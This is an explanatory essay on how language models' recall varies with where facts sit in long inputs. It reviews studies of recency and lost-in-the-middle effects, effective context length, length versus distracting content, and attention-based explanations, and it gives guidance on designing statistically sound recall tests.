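A test with much longer inputs found no drop in recall for facts in the middle of the input. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented measurements of how strongly drug compounds bind to their targets, then asked it for single values. Claude answered every question correctly with 7,000 facts in the prompt, which took up 97.5 percent of its 200,000-token context window. It also made no mistakes on a separate set of 1,000 facts designed to be easy to confuse.

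They did not report accuracy by position, but the model answered every question correctly, so its recall was probably not much weaker in the middle of the prompt. They asked 30 questions about each of five versions of the 7,000-fact prompt. If the questions were spread evenly over the text, about 50 concerned the middle third. Zero misses in 50 rules out a miss rate above roughly 6 percent there, with 95 percent confidence.

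Zahn and Chana attribute the difference between their results and those of *Lost in the Middle* to the task. In the Wikipedia test, several passages can be relevant to some degree, while each of their questions named a drug, a target and a type of measurement and had exactly one answer. This is probably part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because each question in the 2023 test with paired identifiers also had exactly one right answer, and GPT-3.5-Turbo still missed the ones in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a much better model than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

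The same model does badly on a harder kind of recall. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* describes a test called MRCR, which hides several identical requests in a long conversation, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent on a version of this test at one million tokens, and Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent. The inputs were five times as long as Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window, which may also have lowered its score. Neither score shows whether the misses came early, in the middle or late in the conversation.

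Developers seldom publish results by position in the context window. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and found none. The tables mostly covered programming and work by AI agents. Rizwan and colleagues found that the report on the newer Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, gives benchmark scores without breaking them down by position.

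Some models are exceptions and recall facts well at any depth. In *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), the model found a single hidden fact almost every time, at depths from 0 to 100 percent, in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *HISA* (2026) reports near-perfect results at all depths for DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects the earlier tokens that its attention will cover. When the researchers made it select whole blocks of text instead, it began to miss facts in the middle. A company could make a similar change to save computing costs, and users would notice only the missed facts.

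Zhang and colleagues report the most worrying current results. They moved the problem the model had to solve, rather than a fact, and surrounded it with other maths problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did about as well with the problem in the middle as at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100 to 68 percent. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length.

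I would not call this a loss of memory, however.

In five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 percent for problems at the end. Those models often seem to have solved the wrong problem, an easy mistake in a prompt full of unanswered ones. The tenant can avoid most of this risk by putting the question after the lease.

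### Last options and latest instructions

People also use "recency" for two effects that have little to do with recall. One is a preference for the last of several options. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had models call one of two tools with neutrally worded descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last tool, picking the first in only 21 percent of trials, while OpenAI's models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first in 80 to 97 percent. This part of the study was exploratory, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the models' preferences ran in opposite directions.

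Claude could almost certainly still recall the first of two short descriptions. Order seems to work more like a tie-breaker. In a larger, preregistered part of the study, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first of two identical tool listings 72 points more often than the second. When one of the tools didn't cover the region or language the task needed, order made no difference.

Models don't usually favor the last option in a list either. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers moved toward the early options as the list grew, even when the numbering was reversed. In multiple-choice tests by Li and colleagues, the first option usually had the advantage. In their most extreme case, with five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from option A to option B. With the same prompts, GPT-5.2's score varied by only 2.2 points across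 all four positions of the correct answer.

The other effect is following the latest of several conflicting instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as two different ways of capitalizing the same field name. When the instructions came in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69 to 89 percent of the replies that followed either. When both were lines in a single message, all 14 models followed the first line in 72 to 95 percent of such replies. The same model could therefore appear to favor early or late text depending on whether a user puts the instructions in one message or sends them separately.

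Even the result for single messages may not hold for other models and prompts. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints in one instruction. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed the early constraints in a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed the later ones more reliably.

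A model is often right to follow the latest instruction, since people change their minds. If the tenant asks for answers in French and later for answers in German, a reply in German isn't evidence that the model lost the first request. The tenant can check by asking what the first request was. It is also often right for a model to prefer newer facts, since older ones can be out of date. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting sources with different dates and found that they generally did better when the newest source also came last in the prompt. In a conversation, the newest information nearly always comes last, so an ordinary chat can't show whether a model favors information because it is newer or because it comes last.

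### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a tester runs 20 trials at each of two positions, and the model recalls 18 codes placed late (90 percent) and 15 placed early (75 percent). This is weak evidence of a recency effect, because even if position made no difference, the seven misses would split at least as unevenly as two and five about 41 percent of the time.

Each score also has a large margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate one for a percentage, runs from about 70 to 97 percent for 18 out of 20, and from about 53 to 89 percent for 15 out of 20.

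Using the same 20 codes at both positions helps, but not enough to rule out chance here. In the best case, the model recalls every code in the late position that it recalled in the early one, plus three more. If position didn't matter, each of those three codes would be equally likely to be recalled only early or only late, so all three would be recalled at the same position one time in four.

The number of trials needed at each position, $n$, depends on the two true recall rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

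$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size in 80 percent of attempts. For rates of 90 and 75 percent, the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1875)}{0.15^2} \approx 97$$

so about 100 trials per position. With only 20, the tester would detect the difference roughly one time in four.

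Small differences require far more trials. A tester would need about 3,800 per position to tell 90 percent recall from 88 percent. That is too many to run in a chat window, but a user is also unlikely to notice a difference that takes so many trials to detect. For most purposes, testing two positions with 100 trials each is more useful than testing ten with 20 each.

Testing many positions also makes a false alarm more likely. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of model, length and position, and made 27 comparisons between the end and the middle in their main table. To allow for this, they accepted a difference only if the probability of one at least that large arising by chance was below about 0.0004. Six of the 27 differences met this threshold. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's drop from 100 to 84 percent at 32,000 tokens did not, although it would have looked convincing on its own.

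### Random replies and changing models

Because of random sampling, a model may recall a code in one chat and miss it in the next. Liu and colleagues removed most of this variation by always taking the most likely token. Users of a chat application usually can't do that, so they have to average over repeated trials.

But sending one prompt 100 times still tests only one fact. The code in that prompt might be unusually easy to find in that piece of filler, and repetition would only measure that case more precisely. Laddha and colleagues sent nearly every prompt three times, but they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, so the repeats did not count as new scenarios.

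The choice of test items affects scores even when the model's replies aren't random. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which an automated research system largely produced, reports results for an older Llama 2 model on three sets of 200 questions. The model always chose the most likely token, yet its scores on the three sets were 70.5, 76 and 72 percent. A tester who had used the first set for early facts and the second for late ones would have found an apparent recency effect of 5.5 points that came entirely from the questions.

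Scores occasionally vary much more between versions of a prompt. When Zahn and Chana gave GPT-4o 1,000 facts, it scored 93 percent with one version and 0 percent with the other four. They suspect that a hard limit on the input or a systematic refusal caused the zeros. A tester who tried only the version that scored 93 percent would have reported that GPT-4o handled this length well.

The model may also change during a test. Liu and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models, so other researchers could test the same ones. A chat application may show only a general model name, and the company can replace the model, edit the system prompt or change how long the model reasons without telling users. If the tester runs all the early positions on Monday and all the late ones on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like a position effect.

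The simplest protection is to test the positions in random order, so that any change affects all of them about equally. The tester should also record the date, model name and reasoning setting for each trial, and repeat some of the first trials at the end. If the scores on the repeats have shifted by more than chance would explain, the tester shouldn't average the results from before and after the shift together.

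## Does recall get worse because the input is long, or because of what is in it?

Suppose the tenant tells the chatbot early on that the deposit is $1,200, and the chatbot repeats the figure correctly a few messages later. Fifty messages after that, it gives the wrong figure. In those fifty messages, the tenant mentioned the deposit on a previous flat, a pet deposit, and a friend's guess that the deposit was $1,500. The chatbot may have made the mistake because the conversation got longer, or because it now contained more figures that could be confused with the right one.

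Tests of recall by position avoid this problem because they keep the total length fixed. A test that compares short conversations with long ones can't avoid it as easily, because adding length means adding some kind of content. To find out whether length or content makes recall worse, a tester has to vary one and hold the other constant.

### Effective context length

Researchers often describe how well a model copes with long input by its effective context length, the input length up to which it still performs a stated task at a stated level. If $A_T(L)$ is the model's accuracy on task $T$ with inputs of $L$ tokens, and $\tau$ is the pass mark, then

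$$L_{\text{eff}}(T, \tau) = \max\{\,L : A_T(L) \ge \tau\,\}$$

A model therefore has a different effective length for every task and every pass mark.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens on 13 tasks, such as finding a number hidden in a pile of essays or listing the most common words in a long series. It set the pass mark at 85.6 percent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. That choice is arbitrary and affects the results, so the table applies other pass marks to the published scores for two of the models.

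| Pass mark | Llama 3.1 70B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64,000 | at least 128,000 |
| 85.6% | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 90% | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | under 4,000 |

GLM4 looks better with a lenient pass mark and worse with a strict one, because it starts lower and declines more slowly.

The task can matter even more. In *NOLIMA* (2025), the question and the hidden fact share few words. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of only 2,000 tokens on this test, compared with 64,000 on RULER. *NOLIMA* sets its pass mark at 85 percent of each model's own score on short inputs, which is always lower than RULER's 85.6 percent, so the pass mark can't explain the gap.

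The same thing happens when one rule is applied to both kinds of task. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on *NOLIMA* and on a question-answering test. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 36.7 to 17.2 percent on *NOLIMA* and from 86.4 to 77.0 percent on the question-answering test. If effective length is the longest input at which the model keeps at least 85 percent of its score at 4,000 tokens, it is 8,000 tokens on *NOLIMA* and 32,000 on the question-answering test.

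Newer models do far better on at least some long inputs. One version of MRCR hides eight identical requests in a conversation. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that on this version GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent at 512,000 to a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent at a million, well below Claude Opus 4.6's 76 percent. By September, according to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent at 512,000 to a million tokens on OpenAI's eight-item test, and 100 percent at half that length. Mai and Attia explain that these scores measure how closely a reply's text matches the right one, so a wrong poem about tapirs can still earn some credit. Even so, by the 85.6 percent standard, Astra's effective length on this task is close to its whole context window.

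None of these scores show why a model gets worse. RULER's question-answering tasks lengthen the input by adding passages that don't contain the answer, so a longer input also has more wrong passages to choose from. Hsieh and colleagues varied the filler for one model, Yi-34B. At 256,000 tokens, its score fell by about 40 points when all the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the target.

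### Context rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave a name to the loss of reliability as inputs grow. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. Its researchers hid a fact in essays or research papers and asked the models about it, varying the input length (eight lengths) and the fact's position (11 positions). Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the fact were less alike. The fact's position made no notable difference.

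Chroma named input size as the main cause of the decline because the question and the fact stayed the same. That slightly overstates the case, because the researchers wrote facts to match a theme of the surrounding text. In the essays that theme was advice on writing, so a longer input probably also contained more writing advice. The researchers checked that nothing else in the text answered the question, but some of the added advice could still have resembled the answer.

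Their tests of content are more informative. In one, the model had to recall that a college classmate had advised writing every week, and the researchers added distracting sentences about a professor's advice, or about advice the narrator no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some lowered it much more than others, and the drop grew with the length of the input, so length and distracting content seem to worsen each other's effects.

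In another test, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better with the shuffled version, even though its length and sentences were the same. Chroma had expected the opposite, since a stray fact should stand out more in an orderly essay, and has no explanation for the result.

They also gave the models 306 questions about earlier chats, once with a history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. This test is the closest to the tenant's situation, but it is weak evidence about length itself because the full history contained related material that the short version left out.

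In that test, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between two events. It answered that the chat history didn't provide the dates, although the dates were there. A user or tester who got this reply would reasonably suspect that the application had cut the old messages, but the model had received them and failed to use them.

### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the effect of content. They took standard problems in maths, general knowledge and programming, split each one into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the open models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find both.

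In prompts filled out with essays to about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, about as many as it did without the filler. But its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 percent.

The researchers then replaced the essays with 30,000 tokens of blank space. Llama's score fell by 48 percent on a task that only required adding up three numbers from a list. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did no worse on that task, and Gemini improved on school maths problems. The researchers also moved the blank space in front of the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question and distance between the two couldn't cause any losses. Llama's scores still fell by up to 20 percent, and those of Mistral 7B, another small model, fell by up to 17 percent.

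In their last experiment, Du and colleagues gave every filler token an attention weight of zero, much as causal masking does for later tokens, but kept counting positions as if the filler were there. The model could then draw only on the text of the short prompt, with a gap of up to 30,000 positions in the middle. Llama lost 50 points on the sums and 19.6 on the school maths problems, and every combination of model and task lost at least 7.9 points. Du and colleagues concluded that input length alone hurts performance.

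Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for recall. (This is not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*.) The experiment used five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each prompt contained one target sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for that code. Liu compared a short prompt with three longer versions, which all had the same length and the same target position:

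- **Neutral filler:** random numbers, random words, or one sentence repeated over and over.
- **Competing filler:** more sentences in the form of the target, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51.
- **Masked filler:** neutral filler hidden from attention, with the position count preserved, as in the earlier study.

Liu measured the loss as the drop in the log-probability of the correct code compared with the short prompt:

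$$\Delta = \log \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

Losses are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 1 nat means that the correct code became about 2.7 times less likely. The table shows median losses at 32,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the most complete long-input results. The neutral filler is random numbers.

| Filler | Accuracy | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
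| Neutral, visible | 96 to 99% | 0.004 |
| Neutral, masked | 48 to 54% | 1.20 |
| Competing | 11 to 21% (at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 4.76 |

Neutral text barely reduced this model's recall, but competing text made the correct code more than a hundred times less likely. Masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the same numbers did no harm when left unmasked.

That last result seriously weakens the claim that masking isolates the effect of length. If length caused the loss, the visible filler should have caused it too, since it made the prompt just as long. Liu suggests that masking creates long gaps between positions, which the models never encountered in training. The size of the effect varies, however, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

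The evidence that "length is cheap" is weaker than the title suggests. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its accuracy with neutral filler up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models kept theirs up to 4,000, and OLMo-2-1B's accuracy had already dropped to 91 percent at 2,048.

Competing filler lowered accuracy mostly through sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were 97 to 100 percent accurate when no sentence contradicted the river's code and 25 to 52 percent accurate when at least one did. Codes for other nouns lowered accuracy very little. Liu couldn't check whether this holds for longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

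The contradictions also make the most dramatic figures hard to interpret. At 32,768 tokens, a prompt contained an average of 50.5 rival codes for the noun in the question, and nothing in the wording of the sentences marked one code as the right one. A model that recalled all of them perfectly and divided its probability evenly would lose about

$$\ln(50.5 + 1) \approx 3.9 \text{ nats}$$

which is most of the 4.76 nats that Liu measured. A person with a perfect memory couldn't have answered the question either. So the test says more about how models handle contradictions than about whether they can find a fact.

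Longer prompts also contained more contradictions, starting from an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens, so the effects of length and contradiction are confounded, as they are in a long-conversation test. Comparing prompts of equal length separates them more cleanly. At 2,048 tokens, the loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.03 nats with no rival code, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test of the effect of similar text, using natural passages and questions with a definite answer. Each prompt had one passage with the answer and 19 without it. In one version, the 19 were the passages that a search tool ranked highest for the question. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of them with low-ranking passages of the same length.

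Phi-2, a small open model, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5 percent of the questions when it had only the correct passage. It scored 24.5 percent with the 19 high-ranking passages added, and 30.5 percent after the replacement. Similar passages therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it remained. The length of the prompt and the four high-ranking passages still in it may each explain part of the remaining loss. The gain from the replacement was smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 4.5 points, which could be chance, and it disappeared when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50.

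The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the study by Du and colleagues, Llama could still recite nearly every problem after 30,000 tokens of unrelated text, and in Liu's study, Qwen2.5-1.5B could still return the code. Both results suggest that unrelated text does little harm to simple recall, at least in some models. The large losses in the study by Du and colleagues came when the model had to reason.

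Liu also found losses on such tasks. Adding 30,000 tokens of masked filler lowered two models' scores on general-knowledge questions by 11 to 18 points. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space. Thousands of blank tokens in a row are an odd input, so blank space may represent ordinary long text no better than masking does. Liu didn't test these questions with more than 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, so the results don't show how longer ordinary text affects reasoning.

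The best evidence for an effect of length itself probably comes from the simplest experiment by Du and colleagues. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70.6 to 35.5 percent, even though the essays were unlikely to contradict the problems. When the researchers had the model recite the problem first and then solve it in a new, short prompt, it scored 66.7 percent. The tenant can do the same by asking the chatbot to quote the relevant clauses and then pasting them into a new chat with the question.

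All the models in the main experiments on length and competition are small and now old. Liu tested recall with a single artificial task, on models with at most 3 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's score on the test with eight identical requests suggests that the best current models are much harder to confuse with near-copies, though that test always specifies which copy to return.

### Attention on the evidence

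Since softmax weights depend on the exponentials of the attention scores, a little similar text could take more weight from the target than a lot of unrelated text. If the target scores 12 and each of 32,000 unrelated tokens scores 0, the target still gets a weight of 0.84. Adding one similar token that also scores 12 cuts the target's weight to 0.46.

This arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on how far apart the model's training has set the scores, and only measurement can show that. If the target scored 8 instead of 12, the unrelated tokens alone would reduce its weight to 0.09, so length would matter a great deal.

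Liu could measure attention directly because the models' weights are public. For each setup, Liu chose the eight attention heads that gave the target the most weight in the short prompt, then recorded the attention weight those heads gave it from the last token of the question in every longer prompt. With competing filler, the average attention weight fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention weight had dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

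Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of $1/a^*$, where $a^*$ is the weight on the target, explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2 to 8 percent. These percentages measure how closely a straight line fits the data, so they depend on which trials are included. The prompts varied only fourfold in length, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, while their content ranged from harmless to flatly contradictory, so length had little chance to explain much of the variance. However, the gap was similar in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the target's weight explained 32 percent of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2 percent.

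In prompts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance. The losses in those prompts were small, so there was little to explain, but the low percentage still suggests that the strong overall relationship comes mainly from the difference between prompts with and without contradictions.

These predictions come from measurements. Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers would change, so the experiment does not show whether the loss of attention caused the errors.

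### A test with three kinds of filler

A user can run a similar comparison without access to the weights, and can also repair its main flaw by making sure that the question has a right answer. The target might be "The signed lease gives the code for unit 14 as 48271936", and the question at the end would ask what code the signed lease gives for unit 14. The tester then prepares three kinds of filler:

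- **Neutral:** ordinary text on an unrelated subject, without any codes.
- **Similar:** the same text, with 20 sentences replaced by the codes that the signed lease gives for other units.
- **Contradictory:** the same text, with those 20 sentences replaced by ones that give unit 14 a different code from another source, such as an old email or a cancelled draft.

Each kind comes in a short version of 2,000 tokens and a long one of 30,000, which makes six conditions. Both versions have 20 replaced sentences, so the long one adds only neutral text. If the tester filled the whole prompt with codes, a longer prompt would again contain more competitors.

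The three versions should have the same number of tokens, since a page of eight-digit codes can take many more tokens than a page of prose. Token counts also vary between models. Liu found that a four-digit code took five tokens in Qwen's models and three in Llama's. Without token counts from an API, a tester can only match the versions approximately, using an online token counter.

The tester should keep the target at the same relative depth, use the same set of codes in all six conditions, and run them in random order. The table shows how to read the results.

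| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high in all six conditions | Neither length nor these competitors cause trouble on this task, up to 30,000 tokens |
| Neutral filler does no harm at either length, but similar or contradictory filler does about the same harm at both | The content causes the errors |
| Accuracy falls by about the same amount from short to long with every kind of filler | Length or distance from the question causes the errors, or the application cuts the text |
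| Accuracy falls from short to long only with similar or contradictory filler | Competitors do more harm in a longer input |

The third result needs two more checks. First, the tester can move the filler in front of the target, so that the target always comes just before the question. If accuracy recovers, the problem could have been distance or position, or the application could have cut the beginning of the long prompt. To help tell these apart, the tester can put a second code in the first line and ask for it in separate chats.

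The fourth result takes more trials than the others because the tester has to compare the drop with neutral filler to the drop with competing filler. Each drop is the difference between two scores, and chance affects all four scores, so the variance is twice that of a comparison between two scores. In the position test, 100 trials per position were enough to detect a 15-point difference. At similar accuracies, detecting a difference of that size between the two drops takes about 200 trials per condition.

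Sorting the wrong answers can also show how the model failed. A code from the old email means the model found a code for the right unit but took it from the wrong source. A code for unit 15 suggests it confused similar items, and a code that appears nowhere in the prompt suggests it made one up. In Chroma's tests with distractors, Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

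The method of Repantis and colleagues is easier to apply to a real document. The tenant could put the current lease in a prompt with ten notice clauses from old drafts and other leases, and ask how much notice the current lease requires. In a second prompt, the tenant would replace those ten clauses with clauses of the same length about parking and bins. If the chatbot does clearly better with the second prompt over many such questions, deleting the old drafts is likely to help more than shortening the chat.

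## Does a recency effect show how the model's attention works?

If enough trials show that a model recalls codes near the end of a text better than codes near the start, the model's attention may favor recent text. But researchers have at least four explanations for position effects, and in one of them the attention weights don't favor any position.

### Causal masking and residual connections

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out which position effects a transformer has before any training. At that stage its queries and keys are effectively random, so on average no token matches another better than the rest. Each token therefore spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens.

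With more than one layer, even attention doesn't produce even influence. In a text of four tokens, the fourth takes a quarter of its information from each position in the first layer. It does the same in the second layer, but by then the positions hold mixtures. The first position still contains only the first token, because causal masking leaves it nothing else to draw on. The second position is half first token, and the third is one third first token. The first token's share of the result is therefore

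$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)\approx 52\%$$

and the fourth token's share is only 6 percent. Each further layer shifts more influence to the first token.

Residual connections have the opposite effect. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so some information about the last token can pass through every layer without mixing with anything else. The table shows each token's influence on the fourth position, in percent.

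| | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

The last row already has the U shape of *Lost in the Middle*, though every attention weight in the example is even.

For long texts, Chowdhury derived an exact formula. Let $x$ be a token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With $H$ layers of attention and no residual connections, the influence of that position is

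$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where 1 would be an even share. In a 24-layer model, the middle of the text gets about $10^{-26}$ of an even share. Chowdhury calls this a "factorial dead zone", but real transformers have residual connections, and these change the result enormously. If attention supplies 5 percent of each layer's result and the residual connection 95 percent, the full formula gives the middle about 55 percent of an even share. The last token then keeps $0.95^{24}$, or 29 percent, of all influence through the residual connections alone. If attention supplied half of each layer's result, that figure would be about one in 17 million. The shape of the curve therefore depends heavily on the balance between the two.

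Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured each token's influence by how strongly a tiny change to its vector would change the final vector. The resulting curve was U-shaped and ranked the positions almost exactly as predicted (a correlation of 0.99). The trained model's curve was also U-shaped, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points was about 1,000, up from about 100 with random weights.

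However, the recency effect in the untrained model is only one token wide. A user would never notice that, since the last token of a prompt is usually a question mark or a formatting token. In the trained model, the peak spreads over the last 10 to 15 percent of the text. Training must therefore account for much of any recency effect that a recall test could detect.

### Position encodings

The second explanation is closer to the natural conclusion, because in this case the attention weights do favor recent text. For example, if four tokens match equally well and ALiBi's distance penalty is 0.5 per step, their weights are about 46, 28, 17 and 10 percent from newest to oldest. Without the penalty, each weight would be 25 percent.

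In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine this effect with causal masking and residual connections in one theory. They prove, under mild assumptions, that causal masking shifts influence toward the start of the text, while stronger residual connections and encodings like ALiBi shift it toward the end. The shape of the resulting curve depends on how strong each effect is, so the theory doesn't imply that every transformer has a U-shaped curve.

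They then measured the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer of ten trained models and used it to predict the influence of each position. They compared each model's predictions with measured influence on three collections of text, for 30 comparisons in total. The error was the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. In a 256-token text, an error of 0.09 is about 23 tokens.

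| Assumption about each layer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.60 |
| Measured balance | 0.09 |

For the five models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the causal mask, the distance penalty and the measured balance. It came close to the measured curve without using the attention scores that come from matching words. So an average influence curve can reveal very little about which words a model's attention matched.

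In a harder test of the theory, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how influence would shift. They correctly predicted the direction of the shift at both ends of the text in all 12 cases, although four of the 24 changes were small enough to be chance. The measured changes were generally smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B1, for instance, weakening attention lowered the share of influence from the first 26 tokens by 0.74 percentage points, against a prediction of 1.21.

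Most current open models in these studies use a different encoding, RoPE. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. Engineers often blame RoPE for weak links to distant text. Chowdhury found that removing it from the untrained model made almost no difference, because random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change how well they match on average.

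Chowdhury's result rules out RoPE as the cause of the U shape before training. But trained queries and keys aren't random, and RoPE could well affect how they match, so Chowdhury goes too far in concluding that researchers who try to flatten RoPE's effect misunderstand the problem.

A more basic problem is that both theories explain influence, not recall. The last few words of an ordinary text usually matter most for predicting the next one, so even a model with perfect recall should show a strong recency effect in its average influence. Both papers acknowledge this gap, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to recall for future work. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy in English hardly varied with position, so if its influence curve is uneven, that need not lower its recall test scores much.

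### Attention sinks

The third explanation starts with softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it. Trained models often put the unneeded weight on the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. *what i've been reading* (2025), a blog post that reviews research on the subject, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. The models still gave those positions a lot of weight, which suggests that the weight depends on the tokens' position rather than their meaning. According to the same post, about 80 percent of the attention heads in the largest Llama 3 model have a sink.

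A model doesn't need a token to absorb surplus attention weight. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have one extra learned number per attention head in the softmax calculation, which can absorb it instead. A user couldn't tell from the replies whether a model has this feature or puts the surplus on the first token.

Attention sinks can matter a lot even when the first tokens contain nothing useful. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that can suddenly attend only to recent tokens fails badly once the first few tokens drop out of range. Keeping the first four tokens available prevents this failure.

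It is less clear whether sinks cause a primacy effect in recall. Chowdhury argues that causal masking explains where sinks come from, but the derivation doesn't show this, because in the untrained model the first token has a lot of influence yet gets no more attention weight than any other token. A better way to test whether sinks cause the primacy effect is to disrupt them in a trained model and see what happens to its recall.

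### What the training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) did this in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, as part of a study of the fourth explanation, training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters from scratch, on lists of 64 random nouns. There were three tasks, adapted from research on human memory:

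- **Free recall:** repeat the whole list in any order.
- **Running span:** repeat only the last few words, between one and seven of them.
- **Combined:** do both.

Models trained on the running-span task had a recency effect, as expected, because the task never rewarded them for recalling early words. Models trained on free recall had an unusual primacy effect, which was mainly in the order of recall. They recalled nearly every word but tended to begin with the start of the list. After training on the combined task, both GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it sometimes began with the start of the list and sometimes with the end.

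The primacy effect is surprising because free recall rewards every position equally. To test whether causal processing was responsible, the researchers trained two other kinds of model on the same task. A recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a running state forward, also had a primacy effect. T5, a transformer whose input tokens can draw on both earlier and later tokens, had none. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask, but it does show that a primacy effect isn't specific to chat-style transformers.

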